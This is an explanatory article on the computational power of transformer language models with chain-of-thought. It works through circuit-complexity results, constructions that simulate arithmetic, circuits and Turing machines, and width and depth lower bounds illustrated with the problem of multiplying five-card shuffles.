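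*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* compares three groups of 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, which works like the minute hand of a clock; the 12 even shuffles of four cards paired with a five-position dial; and the 60 even shuffles of five cards. With a table of 3,600 products, a person can combine 1,000 elements of any of these groups in 999 lookups. The work and the amount to remember are the same for all three, but only the five-card group is non-solvable, and only its word problem (combining a sequence of elements) is NC1-complete. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes a million single-digit products, yet TC0 circuits can do the multiplication.

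How a task is written can affect its difficulty as much as its subject does. The proof that following a chess game is as hard as multiplying shuffles assumes that each move gives only the starting and target squares. Standard notation also names the type of piece, which may make the task easier. Arithmetic gets easier if the brackets nest only a few levels deep, as they do in most homework, because a circuit can evaluate all the innermost brackets at once, then the next level, and so on. If the brackets nest at most three levels deep, for example, the circuit's depth stays constant however long the expression is. Feng and colleagues' theorem therefore depends on expressions whose nesting has no fixed limit.

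## How do written steps let a small model solve these problems?

A model that writes down running products never has to combine more than two shuffles at a time. Suppose it has read a list of 100 shuffles and written 40 products, so its latest product is at position 140. To write the next one, it needs the 41st shuffle and that latest product, which it already has as the last token in the text. Attention fetches the shuffle from position 41, and the small network looks up their product in a table of 14,400 entries. The next pass does the same with the new product and the shuffle at position 42.

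Constructions for much harder problems follow the same pattern. Each written token stores an intermediate result, attention fetches the earlier results that the next step needs, and one shallow pass computes that step. Because each pass can use any result already in the text, a model that writes $T$ tokens can carry out up to $T$ steps that each depend on the one before.

### How attention finds the right position

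Most of the work in these proofs goes into fetching from the right place. Suppose the model needs the contents of position $a$, and each position $b$ carries its own number. The score $-(a-b)^2$ is 0 at the right position and −1 or less everywhere else. Attention can compute it, because

$$-(a-b)^2 = (-a^2,\; 2a,\; -1)\cdot(1,\; b,\; b^2),$$

which multiplies three numbers held by the position doing the looking with three held by the position it looks at, then adds the results. Multiplying every score by a large constant makes softmax put nearly all the weight on the match. With 1,000 positions and a multiplier of 21, all the wrong positions together get less than a millionth of the weight. The multiplier only has to grow with log $n$.

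The same lookup works for any whole number that a position can compute, such as the number of equals signs so far. Feng and colleagues build their arithmetic model largely from such lookups.

### Rewriting an expression one operation at a time

Their chain for arithmetic looks like a page of homework. Each line repeats the previous expression with one operation carried out, always the leftmost one that is ready. Modulo 11, one of their expressions gives

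$$7\times(6+5+4\times5) = 7\times(0+4\times5) = 7\times(0+9) = 7\times9 = 8.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer can write this chain correctly for every expression of up to $n$ tokens. The width depends on the prime $p$ but not on $n$, because the largest lookup table needs about $p^6$ entries.

The model writes 23 tokens to solve the example, one per pass. It does arithmetic in only four of those passes and copies in the rest. Each line is two tokens shorter than the one before, or four if the step also removes a pair of brackets. An expression with 500 operators and no brackets has 1,001 tokens, and its chain has 250,499. For an expression of $n$ tokens, the chain can reach about $n^2/4$ tokens.

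Because of this copying, the model doesn't have to match distant brackets. Whether an operation is ready depends only on its neighbours. Two numbers joined by × or ÷ are ready unless another × or ÷ comes just before them. Two numbers joined by + or − are ready if a left bracket or nothing comes just before them, and neither × nor ÷ comes just after. The model can therefore decide what to write next from the last token it wrote and five tokens from the previous line.

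Suppose the model has got as far as "7 ×" on the line after $7\times(0+9)$. The layers then work as follows:

1. The first layer counts the equals signs so far and finds the most recent one. Attention gives the fraction of tokens that are equals signs, and the small network multiplies this by the position number to get a count.
2. The second layer works out that the current token is the second one after that equals sign.
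3. In the third layer, the five heads copy the third to seventh tokens of the previous line, which are "( 0 + 9 )". A lookup table identifies a sum that is ready, gives the result 9 and records that the line will shrink by four tokens.
4. The fourth layer checks whether the model has already carried out an operation further left on this line. It hasn't, so the result stands.
5. The fifth layer outputs 9.

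On the next pass, the fourth layer detects that this line's operation is already done, so the fifth layer goes back to copying, now shifted by four places. The fourth token of the new line is therefore the eighth token of the old one, the equals sign.

Four layers with five heads each are enough to solve systems of linear equations. The chain follows Gaussian elimination, which uses one equation to remove a variable from all the others. The whole system is written out after each removal. A system with $m$ variables takes $m-1$ rewritings of $m$ equations, each with up to $m$ variables, so the chain's length grows as $m^3$.

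Feng and colleagues also cover dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. A transformer can write out the table entry by entry if each entry depends on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier entries. One example is the edit distance between two words, which is the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or change to turn one into the other. Each entry in its table depends on two letters and three earlier entries.

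### Evaluating a circuit one gate at a time

Li and colleagues show how a transformer can evaluate any circuit, so they don't have to design a chain for each problem. They number the inputs from 1 to $n$, then number the gates so that each gate comes after the ones that feed it. Each token the model writes is the output of the next gate, either 0 or 1.

The model needs the circuit's wiring, which the construction stores in the position encodings, the numbers that a transformer adds to each token to mark its place in the text. The encoding at each position holds that position's number, the type of the next gate, and the numbers of that gate's two inputs. Attention in the first layer fetches one input, and attention in the second fetches the other. The network at the end of the second layer then computes the gate's output, so two layers are enough for a circuit of any depth.

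The proof uses only AND and NOT gates, which can be combined to make any circuit. If the fetched values are $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is 0 for NOT and 1 for AND, the network computes

$$\max(0,\,1-a-c) + \max(0,\,a+b+c-2).$$

For NOT, the first term is $1-a$ and the second is always 0. For AND, the first term is always 0 and the second is 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. NOT doesn't use its second value, so that address can point anywhere.

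Take a circuit with three inputs and four gates that checks the rule "if the third bit is 1, the first two must both be 1". Gate 4 computes 1 AND 2, gate 5 is NOT 4, gate 6 is 5 AND 3, and gate 7 is NOT 6. Every gate needs the result of the one before, so the circuit's depth is four, twice the number of layers in the model. With the input 1, 0, 1, the model writes four tokens:

| Working at position | Next gate, from the encoding | Values fetched | Token written |
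|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gate 4: 1 AND 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Gate 5: NOT 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 6: 5 AND 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Gate 7: NOT 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the first value is the token the model has just written, and the second comes from the original input. The network computes $\max(0,\,1-1-1) + \max(0,\,1+1+1-2) = 1$. The final 0 means the input breaks the rule, because its third bit is 1 but its second is 0.

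Seven positions need three-bit addresses. Each encoding holds three addresses, and the construction needs six more values, so the width here is 15. For $n$ inputs and $T$ gates, the width is $3k+6$, where $k$ is $\log_2(n+T)$ rounded up.

Precision stays constant, so the model can't store a position number such as 1,000 in a single value or use the squares used for arithmetic. Li and colleagues store each address as a row of +1s and −1s, one per bit, and compare addresses bit by bit. Let $B$ be the largest number that the format can represent. A matching bit adds $B$ to the score and then subtracts $B$. A mismatch subtracts $B$ twice, but the score can't go below $-B$, and each later match raises it to 0 and then returns it to $-B$. The right position ends with a score of 0 and every other position with $-B$. Since $e^{-B}$ rounds to 0, the right position gets all the weight.

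A number format with values from −3.75 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25 is precise enough for a constant-precision model's lookups. Rounding makes these lookups exact, though it also prevents such models from counting.

Li and colleagues also show that if the model's width can grow polynomially and its precision grows with log $n$, $T$ tokens can do the work of about $T$ gates, each of which can be an entire TC0 circuit. The model could then combine several shuffles in a chain at each step, but it would still have to take the steps one after another.

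### Simulating a computer from a record of its moves

Merrill and Sabharwal have the language model imitate a Turing machine, the standard simplified description of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and, based on that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves the head by one cell and enters a new state.

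A transformer can only add to its text, so it can't overwrite a cell of the tape. Copying out the whole tape at every step, as the arithmetic chain copies its expression, would make the text very long. Merrill and Sabharwal's model instead writes one token per step, which records only the symbol written, the direction of the move and the new state.

The model then has to work out from this record what is under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the model adds up all the moves to find where the head is now, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote then. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens are "wrote 1, moved right", "wrote 0, moved right" and "wrote 1, moved left". The moves add up to +1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there during the second step, when the machine wrote 0, so the cell contains 0. If the head has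 never been at a cell before, that cell is blank.

Attention makes the addition awkward because it computes averages, not sums. If the head is at cell $h$, the model at position $i$ gets $h/i$. Cell 3 looks like 0.3 from position 10 and like 0.06 from position 50, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. Applied to a list of four numbers, this rescaling step gives

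$$\text{norm}\!\left(\tfrac{h}{i},\, \tfrac{1}{i},\, -\tfrac{h}{i},\, -\tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \frac{(h,\; 1,\; -h,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2h^2+2}}.$$

The result no longer depends on the position $i$, so cell 3 gives (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22) anywhere in the text. Two such lists have a dot product of exactly 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 if they don't. A tiny bonus for later positions gives the most recent visit to a cell the highest score.

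The differences can be very small. For cells 3 and 4 the dot product is 0.997, but for cells 100 and 101 it falls short of 1 by only about five billionths. The construction therefore needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the chain. It also makes three assumptions about the architecture:

- Attention is the kind that averages over ties, which gives near misses no weight, however close they come.
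- Each position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. Otherwise, a search for the last visit to a cell would find the current one.
- Layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a position's values, whereas in real models it acts on all of them together.

A machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to rewrite is easier to simulate, and the simulation doesn't need the ban on a position attending to itself. The shuffle problem can be solved by such a machine, with one state for each of the 120 orders of the cards. For a list of $n$ shuffles, the model writes $n$ running products and then one token for the yes-or-no answer. Its depth and width are the same for every $n$, which proves the second half of the claim about model size.

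### What longer chains buy

The simulation gives a lower bound on what a model can do with a chain of a given length. If a Turing machine solves a problem in $t$ steps, the model can solve it with about $t$ tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal derive an upper bound from the time and memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate the model. With $n$ input tokens and a chain of $t$ tokens, the computer runs $n+t$ passes, and in each pass the new position looks back at up to $n+t$ others, so the time grows roughly with $(n+t)^2$. The computer needs much less memory, because it has to store only the $t$ written tokens and can recompute everything else from the text with memory that grows logarithmically with the length.

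| Tokens written | Enough for | Can't go beyond | Assumptions for the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log $n$ | No problem known to need them | L (logarithmic memory) | None |
| About $n$ | Any machine with a fixed number of states, including the shuffle problem | Time of about $n^2$ and memory proportional to $n$ | Averaging attention, partial normalisation |
| About $n$ | Anything a Turing machine does in about $n$ steps | The same | The same, and no attention to the current position |
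| Any polynomial in $n$ | All of P | P | The same, and no attention to the current position |

All these results assume log precision. The upper bounds do not depend on the assumptions in the last column. The word "about" in the time bound means "up to factors of log $n$".

In the last row, the problems the model can solve are exactly those in P. Every problem in P has a Turing machine that solves it in polynomially many steps, so a polynomial chain is enough. An ordinary computer can also simulate the model in polynomial time, because the square of a polynomial chain length is still polynomial. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

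The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wider for chains of about $n$ tokens. A model with a chain of this length might be able to do anything possible in time $n^2$, or only what a Turing machine can do in time $n$. Closing the gap would be hard, since even a modest improvement to the lower bound or the memory bound would be a major advance in complexity theory. The upper bound implies that the model can't handle every context-free language unless parsing can be done in little more than $n^2$ time, and no known method is that fast. With about $n^2$ tokens, a model can decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another by exploring the network.

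Li and colleagues lowered the bound in the first row from L to TC0 for models that use fixed-point numbers. If every token is 0 or 1, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible contents. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and output its answer. For chains of about log $n$ tokens, the number of possibilities is polynomial in $n$, so the circuit stays shallow and polynomial in size.

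Counting steps on a Turing machine overstates how long some chains need to be. A Turing machine has to move its head cell by cell to reach data, while a real computer goes straight to the right address. Sorting $n$ items takes a computer about $n \log n$ steps, but a Turing machine with one tape needs at least about $n^2/\log n$. Imitating a program of $t$ steps through a Turing machine can take $t^2$ tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, instead simulate a computer with direct access to memory, which takes about $t(\log t)^2$ tokens when $t$ is at least as large as the input. For a program of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 million tokens, where the older method could need a trillion. The transformer then needs either a width that grows with $(\log n)^2$ or an extra layer that passes a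 running state from each position to the next.

### One model for every length, or a new one for each

Any model that fetches results from a long text needs about log $n$ bits to name a position. The constructions differ in where they put those bits:

| Chain | Layers | Width | Precision | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo $p$ | 5 | Fixed for each $p$ | Grows with log $n$ | Up to about $n^2/4$ |
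| Circuit with $T$ gates | 2 | Grows with log $(n+T)$ | Constant | $T$ |
| Turing machine with $t$ steps | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with log $(n+t)$ | $t$, plus the output |

The constructions also differ in whether one model works for all input lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is uniform: the same weights work for every input, and only the precision changes. Feng and colleagues keep the same layers and width but let some weights grow in size with $n$. Li and colleagues need a new model for each length, because a circuit for 2,000 inputs has different wiring from a circuit for 1,000. The position encodings contain this wiring, so they hold more parameters as the circuit grows.

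This is why the two general results give different classes. With polynomially many tokens, a uniform model can solve the problems in P. A model tailored to each length can solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, a class called P/poly. P/poly contains all of P and some problems that no program can solve, since a designer can build a separate answer into the weights for each length. For example, the answer for length $n$ might depend only on whether the $n$th computer program ever stops. Li and colleagues note that if a program has to generate the weights from $n$, their class shrinks to P.

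The uniform construction is the stronger argument about model size because it shows that a model that writes its steps can use one set of weights for every input length. A model that answers directly has to become very wide, even if it can use different weights for each length.

Li and colleagues defend tailored models as fairly realistic, since developers often use larger models for longer inputs. In GPT-style models with learned position encodings, every extra position needs extra parameters. But they concede that a model relying on such encodings can't learn to handle inputs longer than those in its training data, because training never sets the encodings for later positions.

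Uniformity is also harder to achieve with softmax attention. Softmax always gives near misses some weight, and in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction the near misses get closer as the text gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, note that softmax could replace averaging attention only if some of the model's weights grew polynomially with the length of the text, so no single set of weights would work for all lengths. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that softmax models with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Brösamle and Eckstein say they know of no other such result for a truly uniform softmax model, but the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps.

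Brösamle and Eckstein give up uniformity and keep the chain short. Their softmax model writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length plus the number of machine steps, but its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the largest number of steps it must handle. A common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They also prove that a model with that many layers can multiply shuffles in pairs without writing anything, so this construction needs written steps only for harder problems, such as evaluating a circuit.

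## How much model size do the steps save, in numbers?

The saving depends mostly on how many layers the comparison model has. For a list of 1,024 shuffles, a model that writes the running products can save an enormous amount of width compared with a two-layer model that answers at once. It saves a modest amount compared with a five-layer model and almost none compared with a ten-layer model.

### A list of 1,024 shuffles

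Suppose each level of a model does one round of the helpers' merging with a lookup table. With two levels, each merge must combine 32 shuffles, because 32 × 32 = 1,024. The table then has 120³² entries, about 3 × 10⁶⁶. With five levels, each merge combines four shuffles and the table has 120⁴ entries, about 207 million. With ten levels, it has 120², or 14,400.

A model with a chain of thought starts from the unshuffled row of cards and uses the same 14,400-entry table 1,024 times. The ten-level model performs almost the same number of merges (512, then 256, and so on, 1,023 in total), but it needs ten copies of the table because a transformer shares weights across positions but not across layers. The chain therefore reduces the number of table entries from 144,000 to 14,400.

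These figures are what one method requires, not lower bounds. Following each card separately takes fewer units. Suppose a level merges four shuffles. A card can start in any of five places and be in any of five places after each shuffle, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible routes. The small network in a layer can have one unit per route, which switches on only if all four shuffles make the moves on that route. The card in each starting place takes exactly one route, so five units switch on, and together they specify the merged shuffle.

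| Levels | Shuffles per merge | Entries in the largest lookup table | Routes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | About 10²¹²⁹ | About 10⁷¹⁶ |
| 2 | 32 | About 3 × 10⁶⁶ | About 10²³ |
| 3 | Up to 11 | About 7 × 10²² | About 244 million |
| 4 | Up to 6 | About 3 × 10¹² | 78,125 |
| 5 | 4 | About 207 million | 3,125 |
| 7 | Up to 3 | About 1.7 million | 625 |
| 10 | 2 | 14,400 | 125 |

One layer can carry out a whole level. Its attention heads fetch the neighbouring blocks, and its small network merges them. Five layers with a little over 3,000 units in each small network are therefore enough for any list of 1,024 shuffles. An ordinary transformer of width 1,024 has about 4,096 such units per layer.

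With both methods, the first few added levels reduce the size far more than later ones. Going from two levels to five shrinks the lookup table by a factor of about 10⁵⁸, while going from five to ten shrinks it by another factor of 14,400. At this length, a chain of thought avoids an impossibly large width only if the model without it has two or perhaps three layers, and only if no much better method exists.

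### Depth: about log n layers can replace a chain of n shuffles

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that merging in pairs works for any machine with a fixed number of states. A transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of such a machine with $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers. Each position starts with its own shuffle. The first layer merges it with the shuffle one place back, the second merges the resulting pair with the pair from two places back, the third merges the resulting block of four with the block from four places back, and so on. After ten layers, each of the 1,024 positions holds the product of all the shuffles up to and including its own.

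For a machine with $|Q|$ states, the width is $2|Q|+2$ and the small network has $|Q|^2+|Q|$ units. One card has five possible places, so a machine that tracks it has five states. The width is then 12 and the small network has 30 units, even though the model merges whole shuffles along the way.

Layers save width only if the model uses them well. Liu and colleagues mention a less efficient design in which each of $\sqrt{T}$ layers applies $\sqrt{T}$ steps in a row. For $T = 1{,}024$ shuffles, this 32-layer model would need a width of about 120³² unless it exploited the structure of the problem, which is no better than two levels of lookup tables.

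A fixed number of layers is enough for solvable machines, such as those that shuffle four cards, but Liu and colleagues' general bound on that number is proportional to $|Q|^2\log|Q|$. For four states, that is 32 layers if we ignore the constant factor, while merging in pairs needs ten for a list of 1,024. The distinction between solvable and unsolvable groups can therefore make little difference at this length, although it matters a great deal as lists grow without bound.

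Liu and colleagues' construction uses different weights for each input length and special position encodings. It also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used the standard architecture, apart from some idealisations such as attention that averages over ties, and proved that $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers are enough, or 45 for 1,024 shuffles. Much of the increase comes from layers that remove old results, which otherwise stay in a position's values. If the model reuses one block of eight layers in every round, it needs 89 layers in total, because the block must also compute which positions still take part in the merging.

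The formula also gives the longest list that the construction can handle at a given depth, which is 64 shuffles with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A real model of either depth might do better, since the other constructions use far fewer layers.

Determining whether a route joins two points in a network of $n$ points takes $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+18$ layers, or 38 layers for 1,024 points. The model first finds which pairs of points are joined by a route of at most 1 link, then at most 2, 4, 8 and so on. It doubles the length each round by checking every point as a possible midpoint.

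The low depth requires a long input, because checking all midpoints in parallel takes $n^3$ blank tokens, more than a billion for 1,024 points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would cover networks of up to 2.1 billion points and call this limit "practically unbounded", but the input for a network that large would be about 10²⁸ tokens long. Some of the attention heads also attend to later positions, which GPT-style models don't allow.

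For harder problems, a chain probably saves much more depth. Evaluating a circuit that is given as part of the input is P-complete. No model whose depth grows only as a power of log $n$ can solve this problem unless every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits with depth that small. The best general method known is essentially to work through the circuit level by level. With that method, a circuit with 1,000 levels would take roughly 1,000 layers without written steps, while Li and colleagues' gate-by-gate chain needs two layers for any given circuit.

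### What trained models needed

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth and width must grow in practice. They trained models on 100 million lists of even five-card shuffles, up to 1,024 long, and had the models give the running product at every position in a single pass. They then recorded the furthest position at which a model was at least 95% accurate, taking the best of several training runs. In one series, the width was 512 and the depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers. In the other, the depth was 6 and the width ranged from 128 to 1,024. The results fit two formulas:

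$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ is the width and $n$ is the length of list that the model can handle. Doubling the length therefore costs about five more layers. Doubling the width, on the other hand, only adds about seven shuffles.

| Shuffles | Layers, at width 512 | Width, with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 6 | About 500 |
| 30 | 8 | About 1,000 |
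| 100 | 16 | About 840,000 (extrapolated) |
| 300 | 24 | About 2 × 10¹⁴ (extrapolated) |
| 1,024 | 32 (extrapolated) | About 4 × 10⁴⁴ (extrapolated) |

A standard transformer layer has about $12w^2$ parameters. For 100 shuffles, the deep model would therefore have about 50 million parameters and the wide one about 50 trillion.

The depth formula is based on seven depths, and only its last row in the table goes beyond the data. The width formula is much less certain because it is based on four widths, at which the models handled between about 9 and 30 shuffles. That range is too narrow to distinguish exponential growth from a steep polynomial. The theory predicts only faster-than-polynomial growth.

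The extrapolated widths also can't be what six layers need. The route-checking method handles 1,024 shuffles with five layers and about 3,000 units per small network. The widest six-layer model had room for that method if its small networks were the usual size, but it handled only about 30 shuffles. So the experiment measured what training achieved, which may be far less than the best weights could achieve.

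The experiment supports logarithmic growth in depth, but it is weak evidence that the trained models use Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. They point out that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the four in their construction. But Liu and colleagues' construction takes one layer per doubling, and merging four shuffles at a time takes half a layer.

Other experiments also found shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, with inputs of length 100. For every machine, including the one that shuffles five cards, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate at some depth. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested inputs of length 64, for which the theory suggests six layers. Training reached the target error for more than half of the machines, but the number of layers needed didn't always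 match the prediction.

### Width: a theorem that needs no conjecture

The lookup tables don't establish how much width a model needs when its depth is fixed. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound that holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Earlier unconditional results covered only one layer. For example, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that one layer can't reliably compose two functions once their domain is larger than the layer's parameters.

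In the task that Chen and colleagues use, the prompt contains $L$ functions written out as tables, a starting value $i_0$, and a query that supplies extra inputs $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$. The model has to compute

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

and give $i_L$. The order of the prompt makes this hard. The function that the model needs last comes first and has the longest table, while the starting value and the query come at the end. In a decoder (a GPT-style transformer), positions see only earlier text, so those that hold the long table can't find out which entry matters.

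The theorem states that a decoder with $L$ layers fails at this task whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ is the number of values per head and $p$ is the number of bits per value. The width is $H \times d$, so at low precision the width must be at least about $n^{2^{-4L}}$. With one more layer, a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$ is enough. The same is true of a one-layer model that writes $L$ intermediate steps. On this task, then, $L$ written steps save the same kind of width as a single extra layer.

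The proof represents the model's computation as messages between players who each hold part of the prompt. There is one player for each function, one for the starting value and one for the query. Each layer is a round of messages. A player receives messages only from players whose text comes earlier, and each message has at most $2Hdp$ bits for every token the receiver holds. At each round, the proof keeps a large set of possible functions that would all have produced the same messages. After $L$ rounds, the set still contains two versions of the last function that have different correct answers. The player with the query has received identical messages in both cases, so the model gives the same answer to both and must get one of them wrong.

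This argument limits only how much information attention can carry, not how complicated the small network at each position is, so it needs no assumption about circuits. It does depend on information flowing one way. An encoder, in which every position can see the whole prompt, can merge the functions in pairs and needs only about $\log L$ layers.

The guaranteed saving is tiny, however, because the exponent shrinks so fast. It is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. Take a model with a width of 512 and 16-bit values, so that $Hdp$ is 8,192, or 2¹³:

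| Layers | Least width × precision | Prompt length at which the theorem first applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{1/16}$ | About 4 × 10⁶² tokens |
| 2 | $n^{1/256}$ | About 10¹⁰⁰² tokens |
| 3 | $n^{1/4096}$ | About 10¹⁶⁰²⁹ tokens |

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did the same calculation for a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters. The exponent of ten in the answer has 35 digits. No real model will ever meet this bound. The true width requirement might be much higher than the proof guarantees, but nobody has shown that it is.

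The task also differs from the shuffle problem in that, for any fixed $L$, it takes only $L$ lookups in a row. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can therefore do it, and so can a sufficiently wide model that answers at once. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a smaller saving than the circuit argument would give, from a fixed power of $n$ to a power of $\log n$, but their proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

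### Width when precision is constant

There is another unconditional bound for models whose precision stays the same as the input grows. It comes from parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that AC0-type circuits of depth $D$ need at least

$$2^{\,b\,n^{1/(D-1)}}$$

gates to compute the parity of $n$ bits, for some constant $b > 0$. Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, notes that this bound is tight up to constants and holds on average too, so smaller circuits fail on many strings and not just on a few awkward ones.

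Suppose a constant-precision model with $L$ layers and width $w$ computes parity at once. As Li and colleagues showed, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do the same computation. Its depth is at most $cL$ and its size at most $(nw)^a$, where $a$ and $c$ depend on the number format but not on $n$ or $w$. The depth grows with the number of values the format can represent, so $c$ may be large. Håstad's bound then gives

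$$(nw)^a \ge 2^{\,b\,n^{1/(cL-1)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \ge \frac{1}{n}\,2^{\,(b/a)\,n^{1/(cL-1)}}.$$

For any fixed number of layers, the right-hand side eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$. A model with a chain of thought avoids this growth by writing the running parity, one bit per token. With Li and colleagues' construction, it needs only two layers and a width that grows with $\log n$.

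The same bound applies to shuffles. If a list contains only 21345, which swaps the first two cards, and 12345, which leaves every card in place, the cards end up where they began exactly when the number of swaps is even. A constant-precision model that could multiply shuffles could therefore compute parity. So these models need more than polynomial width to answer at once, and proving this requires no assumption about TC0 and NC1.

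Like the previous theorem, this one gives disappointing numbers at realistic lengths. If we set the unknown constant $b$ to 1 for a rough sense of scale, the lower bound for 1,024 bits is about 4 billion gates at depth 3, about 50 at depth 5, and 4 at depth 11. At depth 11, the bound reaches a billion gates only for strings of about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits. A circuit that simulates even a few transformer layers is deeper than 11, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the width a real model needs for a list of 1,024 bits.

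Extra precision can also remove the difficulty with parity, because it lets the model count. Liu and colleagues showed that one layer is then enough, with the small network checking whether the count is odd. No similar trick is known for five-card shuffles.

Håstad's bound has no strong counterpart for log-precision models, whose circuits include majority gates. The best known result for parity, given by Tell, is that such circuits need slightly more than $n$ wires, and the excess over $n$ shrinks rapidly as depth grows. Chen and colleagues point out that imitating a single attention layer takes about $n^2$ wires, so this bound doesn't rule out any transformer.

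### Parameters: a shallow, narrow model can still be large

Depth and width don't determine the number of parameters if the model also stores parameters for each position. For example, Li and colleagues' two-layer circuit evaluator stores the circuit's wiring in its position encodings, one for each gate.

For a circuit with a million gates and up to about 48,000 inputs, each address has 20 bits, so the width is 3 × 20 + 6 = 66. Each layer has six square weight matrices (four for attention and two for the small network) and a few smaller items, so the two layers have about 53,000 parameters in total. The position encodings add at least 66 million more.

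Most of this storage is unavoidable for an arbitrary circuit. Each gate needs two 20-bit addresses and one bit for its type, which comes to about 41 million bits for the whole circuit. A model that computes the circuit all at once must also hold this information, unless the circuit has a regular pattern. The chain saves depth but doesn't shorten the circuit's description.

The shuffle problem has a regular pattern, so a model that writes out running products uses the same table at every step, and its number of parameters needn't grow with the list. A model that merges shuffles in pairs can handle 1,024 of them with ten layers and about a million with twenty. If the width stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in length only doubles the number of parameters in the layers. For shuffles, then, writing out the steps saves many parameters only compared with models whose depth can't grow.

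### Time and total computation

A chain replaces layers with time, because no forward pass can begin until the previous one has finished.

Suppose the model that writes its steps has two layers, the other has ten, and both handle 1,024 shuffles. The first model stores its results for earlier positions, as models usually do, so each new token adds work at only one position.

| | Ten layers, no steps | Two layers, with a chain |
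|---|---|---|
| Layers that run one after another | 10 | 2,048 |
| Position updates (positions × layers) | 10,240 | 4,094 |
| Pairs of positions that attention compares | About 5.2 million | About 4.2 million |

The chain takes about 200 times as many consecutive steps, but total computation is slightly lower. Whether the chain reduces computation depends on the depth of each model. If both had ten layers, the chain would double the position updates and quadruple the comparisons, and the model would gain nothing from it on lists of this length.

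The difference in speed is smaller during training, because the correct running products are already available and the model can process them all in parallel. The delay occurs when the model has to generate the products itself. For this reason, Liu and colleagues see speed as a major advantage of shallow parallel solutions, although the ones their models learned failed on lists longer than those in training.

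The model has to run any extra layers for every token it reads or writes, even on easy questions, while a chain of thought takes time only when the model writes one.

For harder problems, the chain can require much more computation. For an expression with 500 operators, Feng and colleagues' five-layer model writes about 250,000 tokens, which means running about 1.25 million layers in sequence. The circuit evaluator writes a million tokens for a million gates. It compares each new position with all the earlier ones, so its two layers make about a trillion comparisons in total. An ordinary program that looks up each gate's inputs directly would need only a few million operations.

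## Which assumptions does the argument need, and how do they stand?

The argument assumes that the circuit classes TC0 and NC1 are different, and it also depends on several choices about how to model a transformer. As of 6 December 2026, nobody had published a proof or disproof of TC0 ≠ NC1.

If TC0 and NC1 were equal, a model of fixed depth and polynomial width could multiply any list of five-card shuffles in one pass. Feng and colleagues' theorem about arithmetic would also fail, because NC1 circuits can evaluate expressions modulo a prime. Written steps could still be essential for harder problems, such as evaluating a circuit. The broadest form of the claim, that a chain of polynomial length solves *some* problem that one pass can't, needs only TC0 ≠ P. This assumption is safer because it follows from TC0 ≠ NC1 but could be true even if TC0 = NC1.

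### Why most complexity theorists believe it

In the forty years since Barrington's theorem, nobody has found a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit that multiplies a list of shuffles. A stronger reason to doubt that one exists is that a single fixed depth would then be enough for every problem in TC0. Suppose the circuit had 12 layers. Any polynomial-size circuit of majority gates with a thousand layers is in NC1, so Barrington's construction turns it into a list of shuffles, each of which depends on a single input bit. The 12-layer circuit could then multiply the list. Every problem in TC0 would need only about 12 layers, with a polynomial increase in size.

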